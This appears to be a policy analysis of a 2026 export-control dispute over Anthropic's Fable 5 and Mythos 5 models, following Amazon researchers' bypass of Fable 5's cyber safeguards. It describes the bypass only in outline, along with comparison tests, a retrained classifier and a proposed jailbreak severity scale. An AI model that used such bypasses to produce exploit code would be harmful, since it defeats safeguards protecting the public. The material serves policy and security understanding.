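David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and used to be his AI czar, gave the administration's version on X the next day, Tom's Hardware reported. Unnamed officials added to it in Politico and in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's version comes from its 12 June statement and from people close to the company.

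| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway | The government tested Fable 5, knew the release date and did not object |
| Reaching Amodei | He was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | The retreat story is "absolutely false"; he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
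| The request | Officials spent hours asking the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Officials called at 1pm and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down |
| The evidence | Amazon's findings, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had checked | A spoken description of a narrow bypass, with no details of the threat |
| The danger | The bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable | It exposed minor, known flaws that other public models also find |
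| The answer | Amodei refused | Amodei asked for time and information, and the company never refused to fix the problem |

One senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", the word used in the headline of Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The two sides seem to agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon and that Amodei did not promise to withdraw it. Whether he also refused to fix it matters less than Sacks suggests. Anthropic and the government later needed more than two weeks to agree on a fix, so nobody could have produced one in 90 minutes, and the only practical way to satisfy the officials on Friday was to take Fable 5 down.

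The 90-minute deadline probably came with the 1pm phone call and not with the letter, as Gizmodo's account implies. The deadline would then have expired at about 2:30pm, nearly three hours before Lutnick's letter arrived. That left time for both a blunt ultimatum and a long argument, and each side may be remembering the part that suits it.

Anthropic's complaint about "verbal evidence" is also narrower than it sounds. In the same statement, the company said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. Amazon had told it about the finding before the government did. But Anthropic did not know why the government considered the finding dangerous.

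A column in Lawfare, the legal affairs site, faults Anthropic for dismissing the warning. The criticism is partly fair. Amodei had compared the dangers of the company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and Politico reports that White House officials were baffled when he would not switch it off to deal with a known weakness. Anthropic says it had examined this weakness and found it minor. But a company that relies on safeguards to justify selling a dangerous model should expect officials to react badly when someone bypasses them in two days.

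In July, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cited a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick on the night of 12 June after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The story comes from the government's side, so it is unlikely to have been invented to embarrass Lutnick. If it is right, he used a license requirement for foreign persons to withdraw a product from everyone, including Americans.

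Less than two days passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which limits how thorough the government evaluation that Kessler cited to Congress could have been. Officials told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and an official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. The government had also tested Fable 5 before its release. So there may well have been an evaluation, but it was probably a quick check added to earlier work. None of these accounts includes its results.

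### Anthropic's comparison tests

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave other models the same tasks to try to establish how much the bypass had exposed. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding.

For the one piece of exploit code, Anthropic tested a longer list:

- its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
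- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.7

They all produced the same demonstration. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models, so the work evidently did not require a frontier model. A company source also told Reuters that developers had already patched the vulnerabilities (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

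These results are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained only what a hacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests and had a lot of money at stake, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have repeated them. The inclusion of Kimi is awkward for the government because Kimi is a Chinese model, and Commerce could not have removed it from the world market with a letter to an American company.

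However, the tests compared the models only on the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found. An official might reasonably have worried about what someone could find by using the same bypass on more difficult code, where Fable 5's underlying model is much better than Haiku or Kimi. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but that describes only what it had exposed so far. To settle the matter, someone would have had to use the bypass to look for flaws that weaker models miss.

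Anthropic also described the exploit code in rather favourable terms. On 12 June it mentioned only the identification of minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it acknowledged the code but said the technique involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Yet in a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category Fable 5 is meant to block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By the company's own classification, one of Amazon's results was therefore of a kind that Fable 5 is meant to block, even if it was harmless in that instance.

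#### CAISI's view of the safeguards

Anthropic reports that researchers from CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official, however, told Axios that Anthropic's engineers came to Washington hoping to show that they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said their changes weren't good enough, and the company had to do more.

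The two accounts are compatible, because safeguards can be stronger than any others on the market and still have a particular flaw that the first repair doesn't fix. But both accounts are second-hand, and each comes from a party with a reason to present CAISI's opinion as it did. If CAISI did think the *original* safeguards were extraordinarily strong, that would weaken the case for the order, because Kessler had pointed to CAISI as the place where the department assesses models.

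### Whether the finding supports a military-intelligence rationale

A bypass could add to the diversion risk that Lutnick cited. If a state hacker with an ordinary account could reliably turn off Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the GRU would not need to steal Mythos 5 or deceive its way into a trusted-access programme.

But Amazon's finding supports only one step of that argument, and only weakly. On the published evidence, a GRU officer who used the bypass would have got the sort of help he could already get from Opus 4.8 or Kimi. The bypass also did not depend on nationality, since an American criminal could have used it too.

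The safeguard bypass explains the restriction on Mythos 5 even less well. Mythos 5 did not have the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed, so officials learned nothing new about that model from the researchers' finding. A reason for restricting it would have to concern who was getting access.

Officials already had such a reason before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on *The Washington Post*, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic cut off its access when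 the government asked.

The White House told Axios that this customer had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

This episode fits the letter's language about diversion much better than the bypass does. It involved a company in an allied country, which might explain why Lutnick would not exempt allies. It still does not meet the description in section 744.22, because a telecommunications company is not a military intelligence service and nobody has publicly shown that such a service was behind it. The model involved must have been the earlier Mythos Preview, which the June order did not restrict.

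Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but could not establish which group or how. Two weeks later, Semafor, Albergotti's outlet, described the concern in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) as being about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly the South Korean company. The "group" may therefore have been a customer Anthropic had chosen rather than an intruder. Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the controls, which is odd if diversion was the main worry.

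### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some critics suspected that the order was really a punishment. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had asked for a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On 3 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. Anthropic, the first American business to receive that designation, challenged it in court.

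Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein wrote that, from Anthropic's side, the order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a vindictive campaign. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

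Sacks wrote that people who tied the order to the earlier dispute were wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the two were "completely unrelated". An official also said that the order singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. This explanation is coherent, because a safeguard bypass matters more when the model is stronger.

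Other facts suggest that the administration was not simply taking revenge on Anthropic. Bessent, who told Amodei on 12 June that he was making a "bad decision", had spent part of the spring repairing relations with the company, as had Wiles. The NSA was worried about who had Mythos. Two weeks after the letter, the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back a model.

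Still, officials talked about the company's attitude at least as much as about its safeguards. "They screwed us," one told Axios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models bypass-proof, the solution might be to fix its attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Months of bad relations may have made officials unwilling to take Amodei's word on a technical question that the government and the company could have checked together in a few days. That seems more likely than Lutnick having acted because of the Pentagon contract, which none of this evidence shows.

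### From impasse to withdrawal

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, with officials reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) calls that standard unattainable in practice and thinks it might rule out useful frontier models altogether. Anthropic had made a similar point when it launched Fable 5.

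The discussions then became more technical. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The NSA, the Treasury, Cairncross and the White House science office all took part. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle beyond the lost sales. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the offering.

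#### The letter of 26 June

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies, and the exemption also covered their foreign staff.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and the bypass was in Fable 5. This order makes sense if the concern with Mythos 5 was about who had it, since a list of approved organisations deals with that directly. Fable 5 was for the general public, so only changes to the safeguards themselves could satisfy the government.

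The letter's legal effect was narrower than the headlines suggested. It let Anthropic supply those organisations without sorting their staff by nationality, but it changed nothing for the foreign partners on the list that the administration had approved in the spring.

#### The new classifier

Anthropic responded to the bypass by training a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, not Fable 5's resistance to bypasses in general.

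The new classifier also raises more false alarms, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's classifiers already blocked some requests that were probably harmless. The company calls these requests a "safety margin" and regards Amazon's bypass as an intrusion into it. The new classifier in effect enforces that margin more strictly, so it flags more programmers whose harmless code resembles a security task.

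It is doubtful that the classifier improved security much. Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests, so a user who repeats Amazon's experiment might get a similar answer from the older model. The classifier would be more useful if the technique could also have drawn out flaws that only Fable 5 can find, a possibility the comparison tests did not address. In that case the government was right to insist on the classifier, though it never gave this reason publicly.

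#### The letter of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models four days later. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter that Reuters saw, he recorded three undertakings by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively
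- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to inform the government of any malicious activity

These terms would not stop a Russian officer from opening an account through a reseller, because Anthropic did not agree to verify its customers' identities or to keep Fable 5 out of any additional country. The third undertaking might help the government spot such an officer afterwards, and the new classifier would make the model slightly less useful to him. But even if diversion was the legal ground for the order, the main change between 12 and 30 June was to what Fable 5 would do for all users.

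Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas and colleagues report. The second condition puts a legal threat behind promises that no statute required Anthropic to make. He did not state in either letter, as quoted in the press, how good the safeguards had to be. An official told Axios only that various agency heads gradually approved the changes. Another developer could not tell from this what it would have to do to avoid a similar order or have one lifted.

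The withdrawal also left part of the restriction in place informally. Commerce no longer required a license for anyone, but Anthropic wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its remaining American and foreign partners.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.

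The company will notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, hand over new safeguards for independent testing, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power for joint research on AI security, and it will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

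Early access would not have prevented the June crisis by itself. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and the government had tested Fable 5 and raised no objection. Sharing bypasses promptly addresses what went wrong. Amazon told Anthropic about its finding, but Bessent first heard of it from Jassy, and Anthropic then had to argue to already alarmed officials that it was minor. If Anthropic had brought them the report along with its own tests, the Friday calls might have gone differently.

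Anthropic's published commitments don't specify the number of days of early access or the amount of computing power, and they let Anthropic decide which bypasses are significant. Lutnick's version is stricter on paper because it covers "any malicious activity", with no such threshold. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to report every phishing email, however crude, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The two sides will presumably settle on something in between, but if they disagree, Lutnick has reserved the power to decide whether Anthropic kept its commitments.

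### The severity scale for bypasses

On 12 June Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a bypass was. Anthropic proposed one as part of the settlement, and said it was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It rates a bypass on four things:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
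- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer may raise the level, for instance because the problem has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

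Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have received a high rating. One that did so today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By that logic Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0, since even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit code. The scale thus incorporates Anthropic's position in the June argument, that a bypass is dangerous only to the extent that it gives attackers something other available models don't. This is sensible up to a point, since there is little use in withdrawing a model for doing what a free one does. But each time a developer releases a stronger model, the same bypass in a rival's product is rated less serious, even though attackers as a whole have become more capable.

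The scale might not have settled the argument either. Two reviewers could accept every fact in Amazon's report and still score it differently if one counted the flaws the researchers found and the other counted the harder ones the same technique might find. Anthropic's draft has no procedure for resolving different scores from the developer and the government.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the full draft, still calling it an early version, and asked for comments. It said that the government and industry partners had given feedback, which does not commit them to acting on the scores. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that the June restrictions were a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The scale could serve that aim, but Lutnick's terms, as Reuters reported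 them, mention only "protocols".

Anthropic did open a related programme, through which anyone can report a cyber bypass in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the programme's terms because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected developers, but notes that it pays nothing and covers only cyber bypasses. According to the same article, most other laboratories exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes entirely. A researcher who finds a bypass in another developer's model may therefore have no established way to report it.

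## Telling foreign users from American ones

Anthropic shut out its American customers in June because, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, its access controls could not limit a model to US citizens. A company that sells hosted access in most of the world rarely needs to know which of its customers are American.

### What a provider knows about a user

According to an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company collects users' names, email addresses and phone numbers when they sign up, and payment details if they subscribe. It also collects technical data from their devices, including the time zone and the IP address, which gives a rough location.

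The location is wrong if the user connects through a virtual private network (VPN) that relays traffic through another country. Even a correct location doesn't show whether the user is legally a foreign person. A Brazilian student in Boston is one, and an American on holiday in Rome is not. Commerce read the letter as covering both, so Anthropic had to check users' legal status as well as their location.

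A payment card shows which country's bank issued it, but foreign students and workers in the United States open American bank accounts, and people on the free plan have no card on file. Foreign residents can get American phone numbers too. A work email address suggests who the user's employer is, but an American company may have staff from many countries.

Identity documents are of limited help in identifying foreign users. A US passport proves citizenship, but many Americans don't have one, and US states issue driver's licenses to non-citizens. A foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder is legally a foreign person, because the holder may also have a green card, refugee status or a US passport. To apply the legal definition properly, Anthropic would have had to ask every American user for proof of status.

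The quick alternative was to have users declare that they were US persons. But civil penalties don't require a wilful violation, so Anthropic might still have been liable for every user who made a false declaration.

### Staff, business customers and software

Anthropic's own employees were the easiest group to sort. A privacy notice for job applicants lists nationality, citizenship and right-to-work information among the data Anthropic collects, so the company could presumably have listed its foreign staff that evening. It would then have had to find every internal tool and automated job that gave them access to the models.

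Foreign users are harder to identify when the customer is a multinational company. Suppose an American bank buys Claude for 5,000 people in New York, London and Mumbai. Anthropic has a contract with one American company, whose administrator creates the accounts. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised US companies to work out which team members could keep using a model if a developer reopened it only to Americans. The bank could do this for its American offices, since US employers must check each new hire's right to work, but the people who manage logins usually don't have the personnel department's records. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds contractors and affiliates to the people a customer would have to check.

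When customers buy Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, the platform holds the account records. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to obey the company's rules on supported countries. Those contracts entitle Anthropic to cut off anyone who breaks the rules, but it can't learn from them who is using the model.

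Foreign users are hardest to identify when they reach the model through another company's software. If an American retailer runs a shopping assistant on Claude, each request carries the retailer's API key but nothing that identifies the shopper, who may be abroad. The retailer may not know who the shopper is either. Greenberg Traurig lists internal tools and autonomous agents among the indirect routes to a controlled model. An agent that works for a team of Americans and foreigners has no single user whose nationality anyone could check. The firm also warns that some integrations automatically adopt a developer's latest model, so a company could have been supplying Fable 5 to foreign persons without having chosen to use it.

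### Country blocks and the ownership ban

Developers already turn some users away, but they use criteria that are easier to check than citizenship, the simplest being location. Anthropic's published list of supported countries leaves out China and Russia, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. People get around such blocks with VPNs, and companies by setting up subsidiaries abroad.

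In September 2025 Anthropic tried to close the second gap. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported country, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a *Financial Times* report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that get round controls. The ban also covers customers who use Claude through third-party clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying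 its AI Services*.

Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) says the rules also exclude employees of a company registered in an unsupported country, even if they work somewhere else. The rules don't depend on nationality, so a Chinese citizen employed by a French company in Paris may use Claude, whereas the June letter barred both her and her employer. If the worry is diversion to Chinese or Russian services, Anthropic's test is better because it is based on who could give a customer orders.

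The ban is also hard to enforce. Many private companies don't publish their owners, and a buyer can hide a Chinese parent by registering the company in someone else's name. Alibaba and Moonshot still ran distillation campaigns in mid-2026, at least eight months after the ban. A company that buys transcripts from data vendors, as SenseTime did, doesn't need an account.

Resale is another way around ownership checks, because the person who opens the account may be an eligible customer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that unauthorised resale can trigger an identity check. It also reports that some users who met new checks in November said they had been paying for access for a year or longer. Not all of them said where they live, but if some were in China, the country block had failed to stop them for at least a year.

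### Identity checks and partner lists

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, two months before the order. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. The user photographs a passport, driver's license or national identity card and takes a live selfie, and a contractor, Persona, compares them. OpenAI also uses identity checks when deciding which security professionals may use its models for sensitive cyber work.

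An identity check is useful for work of that kind because it makes opening hundreds of accounts harder and gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggests it could also help against shared accounts. But the check only establishes who someone is, so an intelligence officer with a genuine passport and a plausible job could pass it. An eligible person can also pass it and then let somebody else use the account.

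Lists of vetted partners are the strictest control, but they work only on a small scale because a developer can investigate only a couple of hundred organisations by hand. The developer may also disagree with the government about the result, as happened with the South Korean telecommunications company in the Mythos programme. Vetting an organisation doesn't establish the nationality of its staff, which is why the letter of 26 June had to exempt partners' foreign employees.

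### Screening 100 million users

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 30 million of them US persons and 70 million foreign persons. A screening system refuses some legitimate users and lets some barred ones through. The table compares a rule barring all foreign persons with one barring 10,000 people who work for military intelligence services.

| Rule and setting | Legitimate users refused | Barred users who pass |
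|---|---|---|
| All foreign persons; 1% error of each kind | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| Military intelligence, strict: refuses 1% of legitimate users, misses 10% of barred ones | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Military intelligence, lenient: refuses 0.1% of legitimate users, misses 30% of barred ones | 99,990 | 3,000 |

The first row helps to explain the shutdown, which ended access for all foreign persons by switching the models off for everyone. Even a 1% error rate, which would be excellent for a system built from network addresses and payment cards, would leave 700,000 foreign persons with access. If BIS counted each of them as one violation, civil penalties at the 2025 maximum of $374,474 per violation could reach about $262 billion.

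Barred users are so rare under the narrower rule that most of the people refused are innocent. The strict setting refuses 1,008,900 people, fewer than 1% of whom work for military intelligence. If they all appealed and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people.

The table also overstates how well screening works, because it assumes everyone makes only one attempt. A hospital clerk who is refused may give up, but an intelligence service will try again with a different account. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts give a 41% chance, and about 4,100 of the 10,000 would eventually get in. Screening therefore works best where a second attempt is difficult, which is an argument for reserving the toughest checks for the most dangerous abilities.

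### What changed after June

ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts shows that Anthropic published its updated privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the letter arrived, to take effect on 8 July. The new clause covers an image of an identity document and the information on it, such as the ID number and date of birth. It also covers the user's photo or video and measurements of the face. It doesn't mention nationality, though a passport states it. HSF Kramer wrote that the updated policy says Anthropic may collect citizenship and nationality data, "presumably in an effort to comply with the directive", but it seems to be wrong about both the content and the reason.

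The new policy also leaves out the hard cases, because Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts and excludes business plans and the developer platform. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that the checks gave these users a way to appeal.

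Even so, if there were a second order, Anthropic could now restore access for some consumers with US passports within days. It has a working system for reading identity documents, and its policy allows it to use personal data to meet legal obligations, which would presumably include an export order. It would still not know who was using a business account or an API key.

Some users believe that their nationality already affects whether they keep access. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a paying customer who said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. EconoTimes describes one Chinese passport holder whom Anthropic approved on 31 October and shut out after a second review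 on 12 November, while others with Chinese passports kept their access.

Anthropic's written policy has no nationality rule, and the company did not comment on the complaints. One innocent explanation is that it bans accounts opened from an unsupported country, so a Russian who signed up in Moscow and then emigrated could lose their account. Or it may treat a Russian passport without a foreign residence permit as evidence that the user lives in Russia. The complaints come from people who chose to post about their bans, and Anthropic has published no totals, so nobody outside the company can tell how common either situation is.

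### The case against screening, and the comparison with banks

The privacy objection is partly about the face measurements. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that these may count as biometric information under state privacy laws, and that people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images under contract, and that neither company may use them for marketing or to train Claude. SC Media reports that critics have objected to Persona's data retention and to its investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic. More broadly, a universal identity check would attach a verified name to what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics, which might matter most to dissidents and exiles.

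One objection to a nationality rule is that it is discriminatory, because nationality is a poor substitute for conduct. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand may have left Russia because he opposed its government, yet the rule would treat him like a Russian military intelligence officer.

Supporters of screening can answer that other industries already screen their customers. American banks verify the identity of people who open accounts and check names against sanctions lists. Chip exporters have to find out who their customers are, and BIS's November 2026 rule in effect extends that requirement to the customers of some data centres. Banks serve hundreds of millions of people, so an AI developer can't object to screening on the grounds of scale alone.

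The comparison with banks and chip exporters supports identity checks much better than it supports a ban on foreigners. A bank looks for particular names and suspicious transactions, and may open an account for a Canadian engineer once it knows who she is. If it refused her because of her immigration status, she might sue, since non-citizens have brought such cases against American lenders under a Reconstruction-era civil-rights statute. Chip exporters investigate a limited number of companies that place large orders. Banks and exporters can also check government lists of barred parties, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no names to look for. With such a list and a few months' notice, a developer could screen business customers and users of its strongest cyber tools about as well as a bank does, though the list would not catch an intelligence officer using a passport in a false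 name.

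## Requests made without an order

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Officials had asked it to hold the model back, and it agreed without being ordered to. The administration made several such requests in 2026, including the one that preceded the letter to Anthropic. These requests kept models from foreign customers and a foreign government without the use of export law.

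### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a test and a procedure for new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The test is classified and measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The procedure is a "voluntary framework", under which a developer can:

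- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and nothing limits how long the public then has to wait. Many accounts, including S&P Global's, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window before public launch. Because the 30-day and 90-day periods end at different events, the real reduction could be much smaller than two thirds.

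Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only stops agencies from using section 3 as the legal basis for a license. Section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, including ECRA. Lutnick's letter therefore did not violate the order, although it imposed a license requirement on two new models ten days after Trump had disclaimed one. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue if officials treated the framework as compulsory.

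Section 3 does not mention foreign customers or foreign governments. A trusted partner could be foreign, and a developer could follow every step without sorting its users by nationality. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA are in charge, and the Commerce Department is only consulted.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that under a voluntary scheme, major developers might decline to take part, the threshold might leave out dangerous models, and the review might be too short to find problems. It adds that collecting details of unreleased models on federal systems would make those systems a target. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) worried instead that the arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations", and by the end of June its prediction looked more accurate.

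### The spring objection to wider Mythos access

The administration was making requests before the order. On 29 April, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that an unnamed official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg, and that the expansion would have brought the total to about 120 organisations.

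Officials had two reasons, one of which was security. The other, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, was that Sacks and others thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. This second concern has little to do with misuse. The NSA was one of the roughly 50 organisations that already had access, so the government was presumably worried in part about its own service. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

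The objection seems to have delayed the expansion without stopping it. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, probably as a result of these talks, and about 200 firms had access by early June. Meanwhile, European finance officials were pressing Anthropic to admit local organisations. *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI began offering vetted European defenders a more permissive version of its own latest model in early May.

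Anthropic had no legal duty to clear its Mythos customers with anyone. But when it added a South Korean customer after officials had approved its list, the White House threatened it with export controls. By then, officials evidently regarded their approval as more than advice.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The national cyber director's office and the White House science office made the request to OpenAI, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

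A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports results that partly support the comparison. Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

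The limit applied to all three versions, including the cheapest. The first partners got them through OpenAI's API and its programming tool, Codex. Quartz (2026) reports that access was also available through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that approved organisations could get versions with relaxed safeguards.

Accounts differ on who chose these companies. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds as if it was only informing officials. Altman told employees that the government was approving customers one at a time. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company sent names and the government gave feedback. Most likely OpenAI proposed the partners and officials could object. OpenAI did not name the companies in its announcement.

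OpenAI also did not say whether any of the first partners were foreign. It mentioned customers abroad only when it complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them". The limit did not depend on nationality, so OpenAI did not have to distinguish American companies outside the chosen group from foreign ones.

OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The launch was restricted even though OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, roughly the period set out in the executive order.

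CAISI ran more tests during the limited preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a general release on 7 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that it followed on 9 July. The public had waited 13 days, compared with the roughly 18 days that Fable 5 was offline.

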